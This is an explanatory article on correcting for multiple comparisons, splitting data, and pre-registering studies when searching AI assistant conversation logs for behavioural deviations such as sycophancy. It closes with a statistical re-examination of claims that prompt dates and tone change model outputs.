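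*The Benjamini–Hochberg Procedure Can Fail to Control the FDR* (Dobriban, 2026) shows that the procedure can exceed its FDR limit on correlated two-sided tests of normally distributed results, which statisticians had believed impossible for twenty years. In the paper's constructed example, 96% of the tests are true nulls, and a single random factor pushes them in one direction and the real effects in the other. When the factor is strongly negative, the real effects stand out more, so the procedure keeps more slices and loosens its cutoff. At the same time, the true nulls stray further from zero, so more of them pass the looser cutoff. With a limit of 0.01 and enough tests, the FDR is above 0.0104. GPT-5.6 Pro produced the proof in about 90 minutes, and Dobriban checked it.

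Exceeding the limit by 4% would hardly matter to an evaluator, but one example doesn't show how large the excess can get. The Benjamini–Yekutieli method controls the false discovery rate under any dependence between tests. It runs Benjamini–Hochberg with α divided by 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/m, which is 2.93 for ten tests.

The method divides by 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/m to cover the worst case. If the range from 0 to α is split into m steps of width α/m, the p-value of a true null lands in each step with probability α/m. When it lands in step j, the method can keep that slice only if it keeps at least j slices in total, so the slice contributes at most 1/j to the share of false discoveries. Summed over the steps, its average contribution is at most (α/m) × (1 + 1/2 + … + 1/m). Dividing α by the sum reduces this bound to α/m.

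In the example, this method keeps only one slice, fewer than Bonferroni, even though Bonferroni's guarantee is stronger. Its thresholds exceed Bonferroni's starting at the third-smallest p-value for ten tests, but only at the eleventh-smallest for 24,576 tests. Holm is therefore the better choice for an evaluator who expects only a few findings and can't assume anything about the dependence between tests.

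### The price in data

Strict thresholds make real effects harder to detect. The next table shows how much harder under a Bonferroni threshold, for the assistant that criticizes 80% of flawed plans. The third column assumes slices of 200 conversations, and all figures are approximate.

| Slices tested | Threshold | Deviation that passes half the time | Conversations per slice needed to detect a 10-point deviation four times in five |
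|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.05 | 5.5 points | 130 |
| 10 | 0.005 | 7.9 points | 210 |
| 1,000 | 0.00005 | 11.5 points | 380 |
| 20,000 | 0.0000025 | 13.3 points | 490 |
| 1.3 million | 0.00000004 | 15.6 points | 640 |

The price rises slowly. A search of 1.3 million slices needs about five times as much data per slice as a single test.

Correction mainly reduces the chance of detecting weak effects. For a slice of 200 conversations with a true rate of 76%, the chance of passing falls from a little under 30% in a single test to less than 1% after correction for a search of 1,000 slices. The few such slices that pass the corrected test show a shortfall of about 11.5 points or more, nearly three times the true shortfall. So a slice that fails a strict correction may still have a real deviation.

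An evaluator can lose less statistical power to the correction by running fewer tests. Sutariya and Petersen's toolbox compares each group only with its opposite, and they warn that testing every pair is likely to find nothing even when there are differences that matter.

The evaluator can also divide α unequally, because Bonferroni's correction only requires the thresholds to add up to no more than α. With 100 yes/no features, there are 200 slices with one condition and 19,800 with two. If each group gets half of the 0.05, the threshold for one-condition slices is 0.000125, fifty times as lenient as under an equal split, while the threshold for two-condition slices is only halved. In slices of 200 conversations, the deviation that has a 50% chance of passing falls from 13.3 to 10.9 points for one-condition slices and rises to 13.7 for two-condition slices. The evaluator must fix the shares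 before seeing any p-values.

### Slices too small to matter

A slice of three conversations can't pass a strict threshold, whatever the assistant did in them. Suppose 200 of the 1,000 conversations in a log have uncritical replies, and the evaluator is looking for slices where such replies are unusually common. The most extreme result for a small slice is that all its replies are uncritical. If the feature makes no difference, the chance of this is 200/1,000 for a slice of one conversation, 200/1,000 × 199/999 for two, and so on. It is 0.008 for three conversations, 0.000012 for seven and 0.0000023 for eight.

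In 1990, the statistician Robert Tarone pointed out that a slice that can't reach the significance threshold doesn't need a share of α, because it can't become a false discovery. *Statistically Significant Pattern Mining with Ordinal Utility* (2020) therefore defines the corrected threshold as the largest σ for which σ times the number of slices that could have a p-value of σ or less is at most α.

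Suppose a search covers 20,000 slices, of which 5,000 hold eight or more conversations. Bonferroni's threshold is 0.05/20,000 = 0.0000025. Tarone's method excludes the smaller slices because none of them can reach its threshold of 0.05/5,000 = 0.00001. That threshold is four times as lenient as Bonferroni's, with the same guarantee. The exclusion is legitimate because it depends only on the size of a slice and the total number of uncritical replies, not on how the replies in the slice turned out.

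The smallest detectable deviation changes slowly with the threshold, so a threshold four times as lenient lowers it by less than a point. The reduction in computation can be larger, because once a slice is too small to reach significance, a program can skip every narrower version of it. *Finding Statistically Significant Interactions between Continuous Features* (2017) applies this exclusion to all 2ᵈ combinations of d features. *Searching for significant patterns in stratified data* (2015) derives the smallest possible p-value when another variable divides the cases into strata, so an evaluator could search for slices while holding plan length fixed, for example.

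### Using the overlap

Bonferroni and Holm allow for the worst possible relationship between tests, which loses power when the tests nearly repeat one another. The Westfall–Young method measures the relationship instead. The evaluator shuffles the log as before, here 999 times, and records the smallest p-value each time. The cutoff is the value that only 5% of these smallest p-values fall at or below. The evaluator keeps every slice whose p-value in the original log is at or below the cutoff.

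A false discovery happens only if the smallest p-value among the true nulls reaches the cutoff. The Westfall–Young method counts how often this happens by chance in shuffled logs, which keep all the overlaps between slices. If a search had only two slices, messages with a number and messages without one, the Westfall–Young cutoff would be 0.05 and the Bonferroni cutoff would be 0.025.

How much power Bonferroni loses depends on how much the tests overlap. In the four-model simulation by Mandujano Reyes, the loss was small: the corrected tests had a false positive in 4.2% of runs when 5% was allowed. Arawjo (2026), in *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*, warns that such corrections are too conservative when comparisons depend strongly on one another. *Asymptotic optimality of the Westfall–Young permutation procedure for multiple testing under dependence* (2011) proves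 that, for tests in related blocks with few real effects, no other single cutoff shared by all tests does better than Westfall–Young's as the number of tests grows to infinity.

The method takes a lot of computation, since testing 1.3 million slices on each of 999 shuffles means about 1.3 billion tests. *Fast and Memory-Efficient Significant Pattern Mining via Permutation Testing* (2015) reduces the work by combining permutation testing with Tarone's exclusion. The method's guarantee is also weaker than Holm's in one respect. Shuffling removes every real effect, so if some features do matter, the shuffled logs reproduce the chance variation in the remaining slices only if the real effects don't change that variation.

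### Searches with no fixed end

To use any of these methods, you have to know the whole set of tests. Chung and colleagues couldn't use them in Slice Finder because nobody knows in advance how many tests it will run. They instead used alpha-investing, which Dean Foster and Robert Stine published in 2008.

The search starts with a budget of 0.05, called wealth. A failed test at threshold a lowers the wealth by a/(1 − a), and a successful test raises it by at most 0.05. If the null is true, the test fails with probability 1 − a, so the expected loss from failure is a, which is also the chance of a false discovery. The expected number of false discoveries therefore can't exceed the starting wealth plus 0.05 times the expected number of discoveries.

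Slice Finder uses all its wealth on every test, a policy called "best-foot-forward". The first threshold is 0.05/1.05 = 0.048. A success raises the wealth to 0.10 and the next threshold to 0.091, while a failure reduces the wealth to zero. If Slice Finder tested the ten slices in table order, the threshold after six successes would be 0.26, so the seventh slice would pass with a p-value of 0.20. If it tested the slice with a p-value of 0.41 first, it would report nothing. This is why Slice Finder starts with the simplest and largest slices, where Chung and colleagues expect most of the real problems to be.

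The guarantee concerns the marginal FDR, the expected number of false discoveries divided by the expected number of discoveries. This can differ greatly from the FDR. If half of all searches report one false slice and the other half report 99 real ones, the marginal FDR is 1% but the FDR is 50%. Chung and colleagues also state the guarantee too strongly. In pure noise every discovery is false, so the marginal FDR as they define it is 100% for any method that ever reports anything. Foster and Stine avoid this by adding a constant to the denominator.

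A bigger problem is that Slice Finder tests only slices whose measured effect size has already passed the user's threshold. Suppose each slice has 20 conversations and the effect-size threshold is 0.4. Any slice that passes has a t of at least 0.4 × √20 = 1.8, so its one-sided p-value is about 0.045 or less, which is already below the first significance threshold. If a search began with 1,000 such slices and none of their features mattered, around 45 would pass the effect-size threshold by chance, and all 45 would then pass the significance test. To keep the guarantee, the evaluator would have to count all 1,000 as tests.

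Later methods for sequences of tests with no fixed end, such as LORD and SAFFRON, also use wealth but spread it across the tests, so that one non-significant result never ends the search. They control the FDR itself if the p-values are independent.

Another tool is the e-value, a non-negative number whose average is at most 1 if the feature makes no difference. An evaluator can build one by betting against the null hypothesis. Suppose the null rate of criticism is 80% and the evaluator bets on 50%. Each critical reply multiplies the stake by 0.5/0.8 = 0.625, and each uncritical one multiplies it by 0.5/0.2 = 2.5. If the true rate is 80%, the average multiplier is 0.8 × 0.625 + 0.2 × 2.5 = 1, so the evaluator can't expect to profit.

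The e-BH method ranks the m slices by e-value, largest first, finds the last rank k at which the e-value is at least m/(αk), and keeps every slice up to that rank. With ten slices and α = 0.05, a single finding needs an e-value of at least 200. If the method keeps R slices, each has an e-value of at least m/(αR), so each false discovery adds 1/R, which is at most α/m times its e-value, to the share of false discoveries. A true null's e-value averages at most 1, and there are at most m true nulls, so the expected share is at most α. The proof doesn't use independence, so this guarantee holds under any dependence.

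The evaluator may also keep collecting conversations and stop at any time, because a fair bet stays fair no matter when the bettor stops. But the method needs more data than Benjamini–Hochberg does. Twelve criticisms in 24 conversations give an e-value of 212, which is barely enough for a single finding among ten. The p-value for the same result is about 0.001, well below the 0.005 that Benjamini–Hochberg requires.

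### Knockoffs for SAE features

*Which Sparse Autoencoder Features Are Real?* (Enkhbayar, 2025) used another method, knockoffs, to find SAE features related to sentiment. The data were the activations of Pythia-70M, a small language model, on 4,096 sentences from film reviews. Enkhbayar kept the 512 features with the highest average activation out of 32,768.

A program then made a fake copy of each feature. The copies imitate the correlations among the real features, but the program never sees whether a review is positive. A regression predicts the sentiment from all 1,024 columns, and each feature's score W is the size of its weight minus the size of its copy's weight. If a feature adds nothing, it is interchangeable with its copy, so W is as likely to be negative as positive. The number of features with W ≤ −t therefore estimates the number of useless features with W ≥ t. The cutoff is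 the smallest t at which

(1 + number with W ≤ −t) / (number with W ≥ t) ≤ q,

where q is the limit on the FDR. With q = 0.1, the cutoff was 0.158 and 129 features passed. At most 11 features can have had scores of −0.158 or below, since (1 + 12)/129 would exceed 0.1. The 1 in the numerator also means that the method can't report fewer than 1/q findings. At a limit of 0.05 it needs at least 20, so it would never report any of the ten slices.

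Knockoffs also test a different hypothesis, which is whether a feature adds information beyond all the others. This helps when features overlap, because a feature that only repeats another's information counts as null. But if two features were exact duplicates, neither would add information beyond the other, so the method would have no basis for reporting either.

The guarantee requires the copies to have the right distribution. Enkhbayar drew them from a normal distribution, but SAE features are zero on many inputs. The feature with the third-highest score was active on only 5.2% of inputs. A copy that is almost never zero isn't interchangeable with such a feature, so the true FDR could be above or below 10%. Even a valid guarantee would limit only the average proportion of false positives over many repetitions of the analysis, and any single list could contain more. It therefore wouldn't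 justify the claim that "at most 10% of our 129 discoveries are false positives", which Enkhbayar suggests researchers can report.

### One error or a share of errors

The choice between the two kinds of guarantee depends on how the findings will be used. Moghadasi and Ghaderi chose Holm over Benjamini–Hochberg for their audit of GPT-2 small because they planned to read the description of every significant feature and interpret it by hand, so they preferred strict control over each feature to more discoveries. This is a good reason whenever each finding will support its own claim, because a false one could lead to an explanation of something that never happened.

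FDR control makes more sense for a shortlist. If the evaluator is going to retest every slice on the list with new conversations, a false discovery adds one more test, but a real deviation left off the list is missed. Retesting six slices instead of two takes little extra work. If each finding would lead a developer to retrain the assistant, the two slices that Holm selects are a better basis for that decision.

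The audit also shows that a strict correction can reject features with medium or large measured effects. Of the 24,576 features, 209 had an effect size above 0.5, but only 146 features passed, so at least 63 of the 209 were rejected. Without the prompts about "the keys", 31 features had an effect size above 0.8, and five of them passed. The other 26 can't be assumed to be missed discoveries. With only 19 failures left, the measured effect size of a feature with no real effect typically differs from zero by 0.24, so noise alone could push up to about 19 of the 24,576 features beyond 0.8.

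When a p-value is close to the threshold, minor details of the analysis can determine whether it passes. Mandujano Reyes compared six real models, and three pairs survived correction. Under a second, equally defensible statistical model, one of those pairs had a p-value of 0.0034, just above the Bonferroni threshold of 0.0033. Reporting such a p-value with the size of the difference is better than reporting only whether it passed.

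### What counts as one discovery?

The FDR is the expected share of discoveries that are false, so it depends on how one counts discoveries, and overlapping slices make the count ambiguous. Suppose a search tests 100 slices at a 5% FDR. Twenty are versions of the same real deviation, such as "the user wrote the plan", "the message contains 'my plan'" and "the message contains 'I wrote'", and all have tiny p-values. The other 80 are independent true nulls. Benjamini–Hochberg keeps the twenty, which raises the p-value threshold for the next slice to 21 × 0.0005 = 0.0105. The chance that at least one of the 80 true nulls falls below that threshold is 57%.

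The FDR is still only 4%, as guaranteed, because one false discovery among 21 is a small share. But a reader who merges the twenty versions into one will see two findings, one of them false. The family-wise error rate avoids this problem because it is the chance of making any false discovery, which doesn't depend on how the real ones are counted. This is a strong reason to prefer Holm or Westfall–Young for overlapping slices. An evaluator who wants FDR control should merge slices that share most of their conversations before testing, without looking at the outcomes.

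### Picking from the list afterwards

An FDR guarantee applies to the whole list of discoveries, not to a selection from it. Suppose a search yields 100 discoveries, five of them false. The evaluator sets aside 90 as obvious, such as leniency toward users who beg for praise, and publishes the ten most surprising. Real deviations often have an obvious explanation and false ones usually don't, so all five false discoveries could be among the ten. Half of the published list would then be false, even though the full list met its FDR limit.

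A family-wise guarantee still holds when an evaluator reports only some of the discoveries, however they are chosen. At least 95% of the time, the full list contains no false discovery, so no part of it does either. An evaluator who plans to report only the most interesting slices should therefore use a family-wise correction from the start, or publish the complete list alongside the selection.

### Corrections need valid p-values

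Every method based on p-values assumes that a true null has at most a 5% chance of a p-value below 0.05, a 1% chance of one below 0.01, and so on. An LLM judge whose mistakes are correlated with a feature breaks this assumption, and the resulting false discovery will survive any correction once the log is large enough.

Arawjo found that tests on raw judge scores gave too many false positives. For many measures of agreement on numeric scores, Arawjo also found that the risk was highest when the judge and people agreed almost perfectly. The proposed remedy is prediction-powered inference. The judge scores every conversation, people score a small sample, and the average difference between the two sets of scores on that sample is used to correct the judge's overall average.

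Using human labels to check the judge is expensive in a search, because the judge's bias may differ from slice to slice. Arawjo's software requires at least 15 human labels, so checking 1,000 non-overlapping slices separately would take at least 15,000. An evaluator with a smaller budget can afford human labels only for the few slices that have already passed the initial screening.

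## What do fresh data and pre-registration add?

Every correction for multiple comparisons requires a count of the tests, which an evaluator often doesn't have. When a language model reads 40 replies and proposes that the assistant is more lenient with anxious users, nobody knows how many other descriptions it might have proposed. The evaluator can avoid this problem by finding hypotheses in one set of conversations and testing them on another. Because the second, held-out set plays no part in the search, the evaluator has to correct only for the hypotheses tested on it.

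### Splitting the log

The evaluator randomly divides the log in two before looking at it. They can explore the first half freely, including by reading replies, redrawing slices and changing the rule for refusals. They end the search by writing a shortlist, then test each item on it once on the second half. Similar conversations have to stay in the same half, so the evaluator should divide the log by user, much as Pope and colleagues divided theirs by prompt.

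Suppose the search covers the 1,313,600 slices with up to three conditions that 100 yes/no features allow. A slice's z-score is its deviation divided by the standard error. The table compares testing every slice on the full log with testing a shortlist on the second half, for a slice that has 200 conversations in the full log:

| | All slices, full log | Shortlist of 20, second half |
|---|---|---|
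| Bonferroni threshold | 0.05/1,313,600 = 0.00000004 | 0.05/20 = 0.0025 |
| z-score needed | 5.5 | 3.0 |
| Equivalent z-score on the full log | 5.5 | 3.0 × √2 = 4.3 |
| Deviation needed | 15.6 points | 12.1 points |

The factor √2 is there because halving the number of conversations makes the standard error √2 times as large.

Splitting the log makes a real deviation easier to confirm only if its slice makes the shortlist. A deviation of 4.3 standard errors on the full log shrinks to about 3.0 on the first half, and about 3,500 of 1.3 million slices with no real deviation will exceed that by chance. If the evaluator ranks slices by z-score, the cutoff for the top 20 is about 4.3 on the first half, equivalent to 6.1 on the full log. The real deviation has roughly a 10% chance of making the list and then a 50% chance of passing the test, or 5% overall. Testing every slice on the full log would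 have given it about an 11% chance.

A longer shortlist makes little difference. With 250 slices, a slice needs a z-score of about 3.7 at both stages, each equivalent to 5.3 on the full log. So if a program can list every slice in advance, testing them all on the full log and correcting for the number of tests will usually find more than splitting the log.

Splitting the data is worthwhile when nobody can count how many hypotheses were considered, as when a language model proposes them. It also helps when the evaluator has reasons for the shortlist that come from outside the first half of the data. For example, earlier studies of sycophancy justify putting authorship on the list, even if 3,500 meaningless slices have higher z-scores.

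New conversations are better than a held-out half of the log, because the two halves come from the same weeks, users and judge, and so share any bias the judge has. For an AI system, new conversations are often easy to generate, and the evaluator can choose which slices to fill and vary one property of the prompt at a time. With a shortlist of 20 slices, detecting a 10-point deviation four times in five takes about 240 conversations per slice, or 4,800 in all. The full search would need 640 per slice.

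### Using held-out data twice

Held-out data stop protecting against chance findings once their results influence what the evaluator tries next. *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* (Dwork, Feldman and colleagues, 2015) describes how easily this happens, for example when people repeatedly tune a model's settings on the same test set.

Suppose an evaluator checks 100 independent yes/no features, none of which matters, on the held-out half. None looks remarkable, but the evaluator notes which answer to each goes with slightly more criticism. The evaluator then scores every conversation, adding 1 for each of those answers and subtracting 1 for each opposite answer. On the same held-out data, this score will seem to predict criticism with a z-score of about 8. Chance alone puts each feature's z-score an average of 0.8 away from zero. The scoring makes all 100 count as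 positive, so they add up to about 80, and the standard error of the sum is √100 = 10.

Correcting for 101 tests doesn't help, because it requires a z-score of only about 3.5. The score was chosen from 2¹⁰⁰ possible scores using the held-out data.

This kind of counting also lets an evaluator reuse held-out data safely. If all the evaluator has learned from the data is k yes/no answers, those answers could have led to at most 2ᵏ different next hypotheses, so correcting for 2ᵏ hypotheses is enough. For 100 answers, the required z-score is about 11.8, which the meaningless score does not reach.

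A method called SparseValidate keeps the number of possible sets of answers small. It returns only yes/no answers, and it works well when nearly all of them are the same, because few sets of answers fit that pattern. If at most three of 100 hypotheses fail on the held-out data, there are 166,751 possible sets instead of about 10³⁰.

Dwork and colleagues also propose Thresholdout, which compares the rate in the search data with the rate in the held-out data. If the two are close, it reports only that. If they are far apart, it gives a noisy estimate of the held-out rate. The number of questions it can answer grows exponentially with the size of the held-out data, as long as the number of failed hypotheses grows no faster than the square of that size. *The Generic Holdout* (2018) treats this limit on failures as a drawback and proposes a method that gives only yes/no answers but covers a broader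 class of hypotheses.

The guarantees for methods that reuse data describe how the number of questions an evaluator can safely ask grows with the size of the dataset, but they don't give the actual number for a log of 5,000 conversations. While the AI system is still available, collecting more conversations is simpler than reusing old ones. Reuse methods are more useful when fresh data are scarce, as with expensive human labels.

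### Correcting the estimate without splitting

Clinical researchers can't order another 4,800 patients, and halving a trial is costly. León and Anderson (2026), in *Inference for Standard Trial Estimands after Data-Driven Subgroup Discovery*, use all the patients for both the search and the estimate, then subtract the luck that the search has added. Their method works like this:

1. List the candidate subgroups without looking at the outcomes. Two measurements with four cut points each give 16 conditions, and at most 136 subgroups with one or two conditions.
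2. Estimate the treatment's effect in each subgroup, and how much each patient influences that estimate.
3. Give every patient a random weight and shift all the estimates accordingly. Overlapping subgroups share patients, so their estimates move together.
4. Apply the original selection rule to the shifted estimates, and record how much the weights raised the winner.
5. Repeat this thousands of times and subtract the average rise from the original winner's estimate.

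In the earlier example, an assistant criticized 80% of plans in each of 1,000 slices, yet the highest measured rate was about 89%. This correction would remove about 6.5 of those 9 points. Each shifted rate contains equal amounts of noise from the original sample and from the weights. The highest of 1,000 such rates is therefore √2 times as far above 80% as it would be with only one source of noise. Half of that distance comes from the weights, so the estimated luck is √2/2, or 71%, of the real luck. León and Anderson prove that the remaining error can be about as large as the standard error.

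They tested the method on simulated trials in which the treatment had no effect in one subgroup and helped everyone else. Three search methods looked for a subgroup that the treatment harmed. They measured harm by the hazard ratio, which is the rate of the bad outcome with the treatment divided by the rate without it. The uncorrected estimates were 57–63% too high, while the corrected ones were within 10% of the true value. But the searches reported a harmed subgroup in 66%, 70% and 98% of the trials, although none existed, and the correction doesn't lower those rates. It only estimates the size of the deviation in the chosen slice, so the evaluator still needs a method such as Holm's or a shuffled log to test whether there is any deviation.

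But on data from a real breast cancer trial, this method gave different results from a slower one that reruns the search each time. For one subgroup, the corrected hazard ratio was 1.44 with this method and 1.94 with the slower one. For another, the two methods gave 1.11 and 0.89, which are on opposite sides of 1, the value for no effect.

The theory also requires the search to rank subgroups by the same number the researcher reports, and the list of candidates to stay fixed. A search through a fixed list of features can meet both conditions, but hypotheses a language model writes after reading the replies fail the second, because different replies would have led to a different list.

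### What a registration has to fix

Held-out data don't stop the evaluator from choosing how to analyze them. In the earlier example of 20 refusals, the p-value was 0.0004 or 0.46 depending on how the evaluator counted them. Pre-registration means fixing and recording the hypotheses and the analysis before seeing the data, usually in a public registry that adds a date. A registration for the authorship test might look like this:

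| What to fix | Entry |
|---|---|
| Feature | Each plan goes out twice, with and without the sentence "I wrote this plan" |
| Outcome | Share of replies that point out at least one flaw |
| Judge | Exact model version and prompt, with a check against people on 200 replies |
| Model | Exact version, system prompt, sampling settings and dates |
| Sample size | 240 new plans, one reply to each form |
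| Exclusions | Refusals count as uncritical; rerun an unreadable verdict once, then drop it |
| Tests corrected together | The 20 shortlisted slices, with Holm's method at 0.05 |

Lin (2026), in *A validity-guided workflow for robust large language model research in psychology*, recommends choosing one or a few main comparisons and applying a correction such as Holm's to them. A limited set of secondary tests can use FDR control. For open-ended exploration, Lin recommends reporting estimates with their uncertainty, without claiming significance. Researchers should also list the prompts they tried and abandoned, and say what counts as one independent observation, since 20 replies to the same prompt are not 20 independent pieces of evidence.

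Some registrations go into far more detail. *What Does a Harness Repair?* (2026) reports a series of experiments on a single language model. For one study, the researchers registered the rules for reading answers, the command that ran the model, and the graphics card and its driver. They allowed themselves one change of card before the first replication run, and made it, but committed to stopping if anything changed later.

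A registration helps readers see how changes to the planned analysis affect the results. *IatroBench* (2026), a study of what language models leave out of medical answers, includes a table comparing each registered test with the test the researchers ran. They had planned to exclude empty outputs, but instead gave GPT-5.2's empty outputs a score of 4 on their harm scale. They also analyzed single responses instead of the planned averages for each scenario. Under the registered rules, five of six models passed the first test and GPT-5.2 did not (p = 0.08). Counting an empty answer as a harmful omission is defensible, but without the registration, readers couldn't have known that GPT-5.2's result depended on these changes.

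### Checking papers against registrations

*RegCheck* (Cummins, Clarke and colleagues, 2026) cites studies from several fields that found frequent departures from registrations, often not mentioned in the paper. In one survey, only 34.3% of reviewers for medical journals had looked at a trial's registry entry in the previous two years.

Their tool, also called RegCheck, makes the comparison faster. The user supplies a registration and a paper and chooses what to compare, such as sample size or exclusions. The program splits both documents into short overlapping passages and uses embeddings to find the ones most relevant to each item. A language model then classifies each item separately as a deviation, no deviation or insufficient evidence, and links its verdict to exact quotations. Cummins and colleagues illustrate this with an invented trial containing a deviation that is easy to miss.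 The paper excludes patients with a kidney function score below 45, while the registered limit was 30.

RegCheck's developers have not yet formally measured its accuracy, and they tell users to verify everything. It seemed generally very accurate to them in testing, but that is weak evidence because they built it. RegCheck also can't help when a registration is too vague to contradict, or when researchers ran a second analysis and mentioned it in neither the registration nor the paper.

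### A model that anyone can query first

A survey researcher who registers a study can't know the answers, because nobody has asked the questions yet. An evaluator can query a released model at any time, try 96 analyses, choose the one that works and only then register it. The registration date doesn't show what the evaluator had already seen. Testing on new prompts would expose a chance pattern, but not an artifact of the chosen setup, such as a biased judge.

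Thomas and colleagues propose pre-registering a study on a model that doesn't exist yet. The researcher settles the procedure on current models, registers it with a rule for which future models qualify, and runs it on the first qualifying model to come out. The rule has to be precise enough for an outsider to apply it to any new release. It should also set a maximum rate of invalid outputs, so that the researcher discards a model that exceeds it and moves to the next.

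They tested the idea on the two tasks described earlier, the 2020 peer reviews and the food diaries, where the true effect is zero. They ran 11 setups, which differed in prompts, settings and batching, on 20 models from four companies. Whenever a setup produced a false effect on one model, they checked whether it also produced one on the next model. It did not in 17 of 23 cases for the reviews and 32 of 44 for the food diaries.

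They also followed their own advice and registered the experiment on March 25, 2026. Six days later, xAI's Grok 4.20 became the first eligible release. Of the seven setups that had produced false effects on the previous model, only one did so on Grok 4.20.

The food diaries provide little evidence that false effects don't transfer between models. About a quarter of all valid setups in that task reached the threshold, and 27% of those that had worked on one model worked again on the next. Having worked before made almost no difference, so most of these "hacks" were probably luck, and any retest would have exposed them. In the peer reviews, about 12% of all setups produced a false effect, compared with 26% of those that had done so on the previous model. Some setups evidently push different models in the same direction, and pre-registration for the next model will not catch all of them.

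Waiting for a newer model is not enough without registration. Four of the six models released after the registration still had at least one setup that produced a false effect, and a researcher free to search would have found it. A researcher could also register many setups privately and reveal only the one that produced an effect by chance. Registries try to prevent this by blocking near-duplicate entries or making every registration public after a set period.

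The protocol didn't noticeably reduce the chance of detecting real effects. When Thomas and colleagues resampled the food diaries so that the second day really was lower more often, the next model confirmed the effect about as often as a second measurement with the same model did. The median wait for an eligible model release would have been about ten days. The evidence comes from only two yes/no labeling tasks with 100 items each.

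The protocol suits some claims about AI behavior better than others. In these experiments the language model was a measuring instrument, so researchers could replace it. But the evaluator is studying the assistant itself, so if the next version doesn't go easy on authors, the original finding may have been false, or the developer may have fixed the problem. Registering for the next release works well for a claim about assistants in general, or for choosing the judge. For a claim about one version, it's better to register the analysis, run it on new prompts, and publish a log of everything tried beforehand.

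### Room for exploration

People often complain that pre-registration stifles exploration, and the complaint has some merit in this field. Researchers rarely write a good judging prompt on the first attempt, and the most interesting slice may be one that nobody thought of in advance. Lin acknowledges that trial and error with prompts can seem at odds with a rigid plan, and suggests registering in two stages. Researchers first register how they will develop and validate the measuring instrument. Once it works, they register the final experimental protocol before collecting the main data.

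For the invented assistant, the first registration might allow any number of changes to the judge's prompt on 200 labeled replies, then require 90% agreement between the judge and people on another 200. The second would contain the table above. Researchers can still make changes after that, but Lin asks them to explain the changes and report the registered analysis next to the new one.

Registration limits only what counts as a confirmed result. An evaluator who notices something odd in the second half of the log can still describe it, label it as exploratory and test it on new conversations. This is possible when anyone can still query the system. If the developer has withdrawn the model and the pattern turns up in the last unused data, the evaluator can publish it as a hypothesis but may never be able to test it.

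## Do reported effects of prompt wording hold up?

Many claims about AI behavior were not preregistered. Someone notices that a model seems to react to a detail of the prompt, tests it a few hundred times and publishes a p-value. Four such claims were published with enough numbers to recheck: that GPT-4 Turbo wrote less when told it was December, that GPT-4o answered rude questions more accurately than polite ones, that tips and threats improve answers, and that the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 wrote code that was less secure for clients China's government dislikes.

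### A shorter December

In late 2023, ChatGPT users complained that the model had become lazy, explaining tasks instead of doing them. According to CIO Dive, OpenAI said it had not updated the model since November 11. One theory was that the model had learned from its training text that people slow down in December.

Rob Lynch, head of product at the legal data company UniCourt, tested whether the date in a system prompt (standing instructions that come before the user's message) affects the length of GPT-4 Turbo's responses. He used a single user prompt, which asked for machine learning code without libraries, and collected 477 completions with a May date in the system prompt and 477 with a December date. They averaged 4,298 characters with the May date and 4,086 with the December date, and a t-test gave p < 0.00000023.

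The difference of 212 characters is about 5%. The p-value corresponds to 5.2 standard errors, so one standard error is about 41 characters and the standard deviation of single completions is about 630. The effect size is therefore about 0.34, closer to small than to large.

Some users could not reproduce the result. Matei Zaharia, a computer scientist at Berkeley, told CIO Dive that the difference was small and "could well just be due to chance". He was right that the difference was small, but chance is a poor explanation for such a low p-value. Even if Lynch had tried 1,000 comparisons without reporting them, the Bonferroni-corrected p-value would be about 0.0002.

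Ian Arawjo, then a postdoctoral fellow at Harvard, raised another objection. *Is ChatGPT becoming lazy and on a winter break?* (Van der Watt, 2023) reports that he considered the t-test invalid because completion lengths don't follow a normal distribution. Arawjo ran a test suited to such data and found no significant difference.

Despite this objection, the t-test was probably adequate, because the average of 477 lengths is close to normally distributed even when single lengths are not. The usual alternative, a rank-based test, checks whether a random December completion tends to be shorter than a random May one, rather than whether the means differ. Suppose 7% of the December completions broke off about 3,000 characters early and the rest were unaffected. The mean would fall by about 210 characters, but a rank-based test on samples of this size would give p ≈ 0.06. Van der Watt does not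 give the size of Arawjo's sample. With 80 completions per month, even a t-test would miss an effect size of 0.34 more than 40% of the time.

The main weakness of Lynch's test is that it used one prompt and two dates. His 477 completions measure the response to that prompt very precisely, but they give no information about other prompts. They also don't show that December itself matters. If any change of date shifted the length by a couple of hundred characters in a random direction, December would come out shorter than May half the time. A better test would use all twelve months and many prompts. The theory predicts that December will be among the shortest months on most prompts, while by chance it would be the shortest on one in twelve.

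The test supports only the claim that the two system prompts produced programs of different average length for one coding task. It doesn't show that the model was imitating a winter break, or that the shorter programs were worse.

### Two questions out of fifty

The study of rudeness has the same weakness, though it is less obvious. For *Mind Your Tone*, Dobariya and Kumar (2025) had ChatGPT write 50 multiple-choice questions on mathematics, science and history. They put each question to GPT-4o ten times in each of five tones, from very polite ("Would you be so kind as to solve the following question?") to very rude ("You poor creature, do you even know how to solve this?"). Accuracy rose steadily with rudeness, from 80.8% for very polite prompts to 84.8% for very rude ones.

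Five tones make ten pairs, and eight of the ten paired t-tests had p-values below 0.05. Seven of the eight remain significant after correction with either Holm's method or Benjamini–Hochberg, and six after Bonferroni. The eighth, polite against neutral (p = 0.0441), is not significant after any of the three corrections.

The problem is that the tests compare the four-point gap, which is two questions out of 50, with the variation between runs, and that variation was tiny. With very polite prompts, every run scored either 80% or 82%, and the average was 80.8%, so six runs had 40 correct answers and four had 41. The variance of the number correct is then 0.24. That is about what you would get if one question were answered by coin flip and the other 49 always came out the same way, so the ten runs are close to ten copies of one test.

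The unit of analysis is whatever a test counts as one independent observation. Dobariya and Kumar counted runs, which is fine for a claim about these 50 questions, but a claim about how GPT-4o answers questions in general requires treating each question as one observation.

Suppose rudeness turned two wrong answers into right ones and left the other 48 unchanged. If tone made no difference in general, each changed answer would be equally likely to go either way, so the p-value is the probability that both go the same way, 2 × (1/2)² = 0.5. It would be higher if other answers had also changed in both directions and left the same net gain of two. The smallest change that could reach p < 0.05 is six answers, all in the same direction (2 × (1/2)⁶ = 0.03), which is a gap of 12 points. Tone could also have raised the probability of a correct answer slightly on many questions, which a test on questions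 might detect, but then the scores should have varied more from run to run than they did.

Correcting for multiple comparisons doesn't fix this, and running the same 50 questions a thousand times would only shrink the p-values without testing any new questions.

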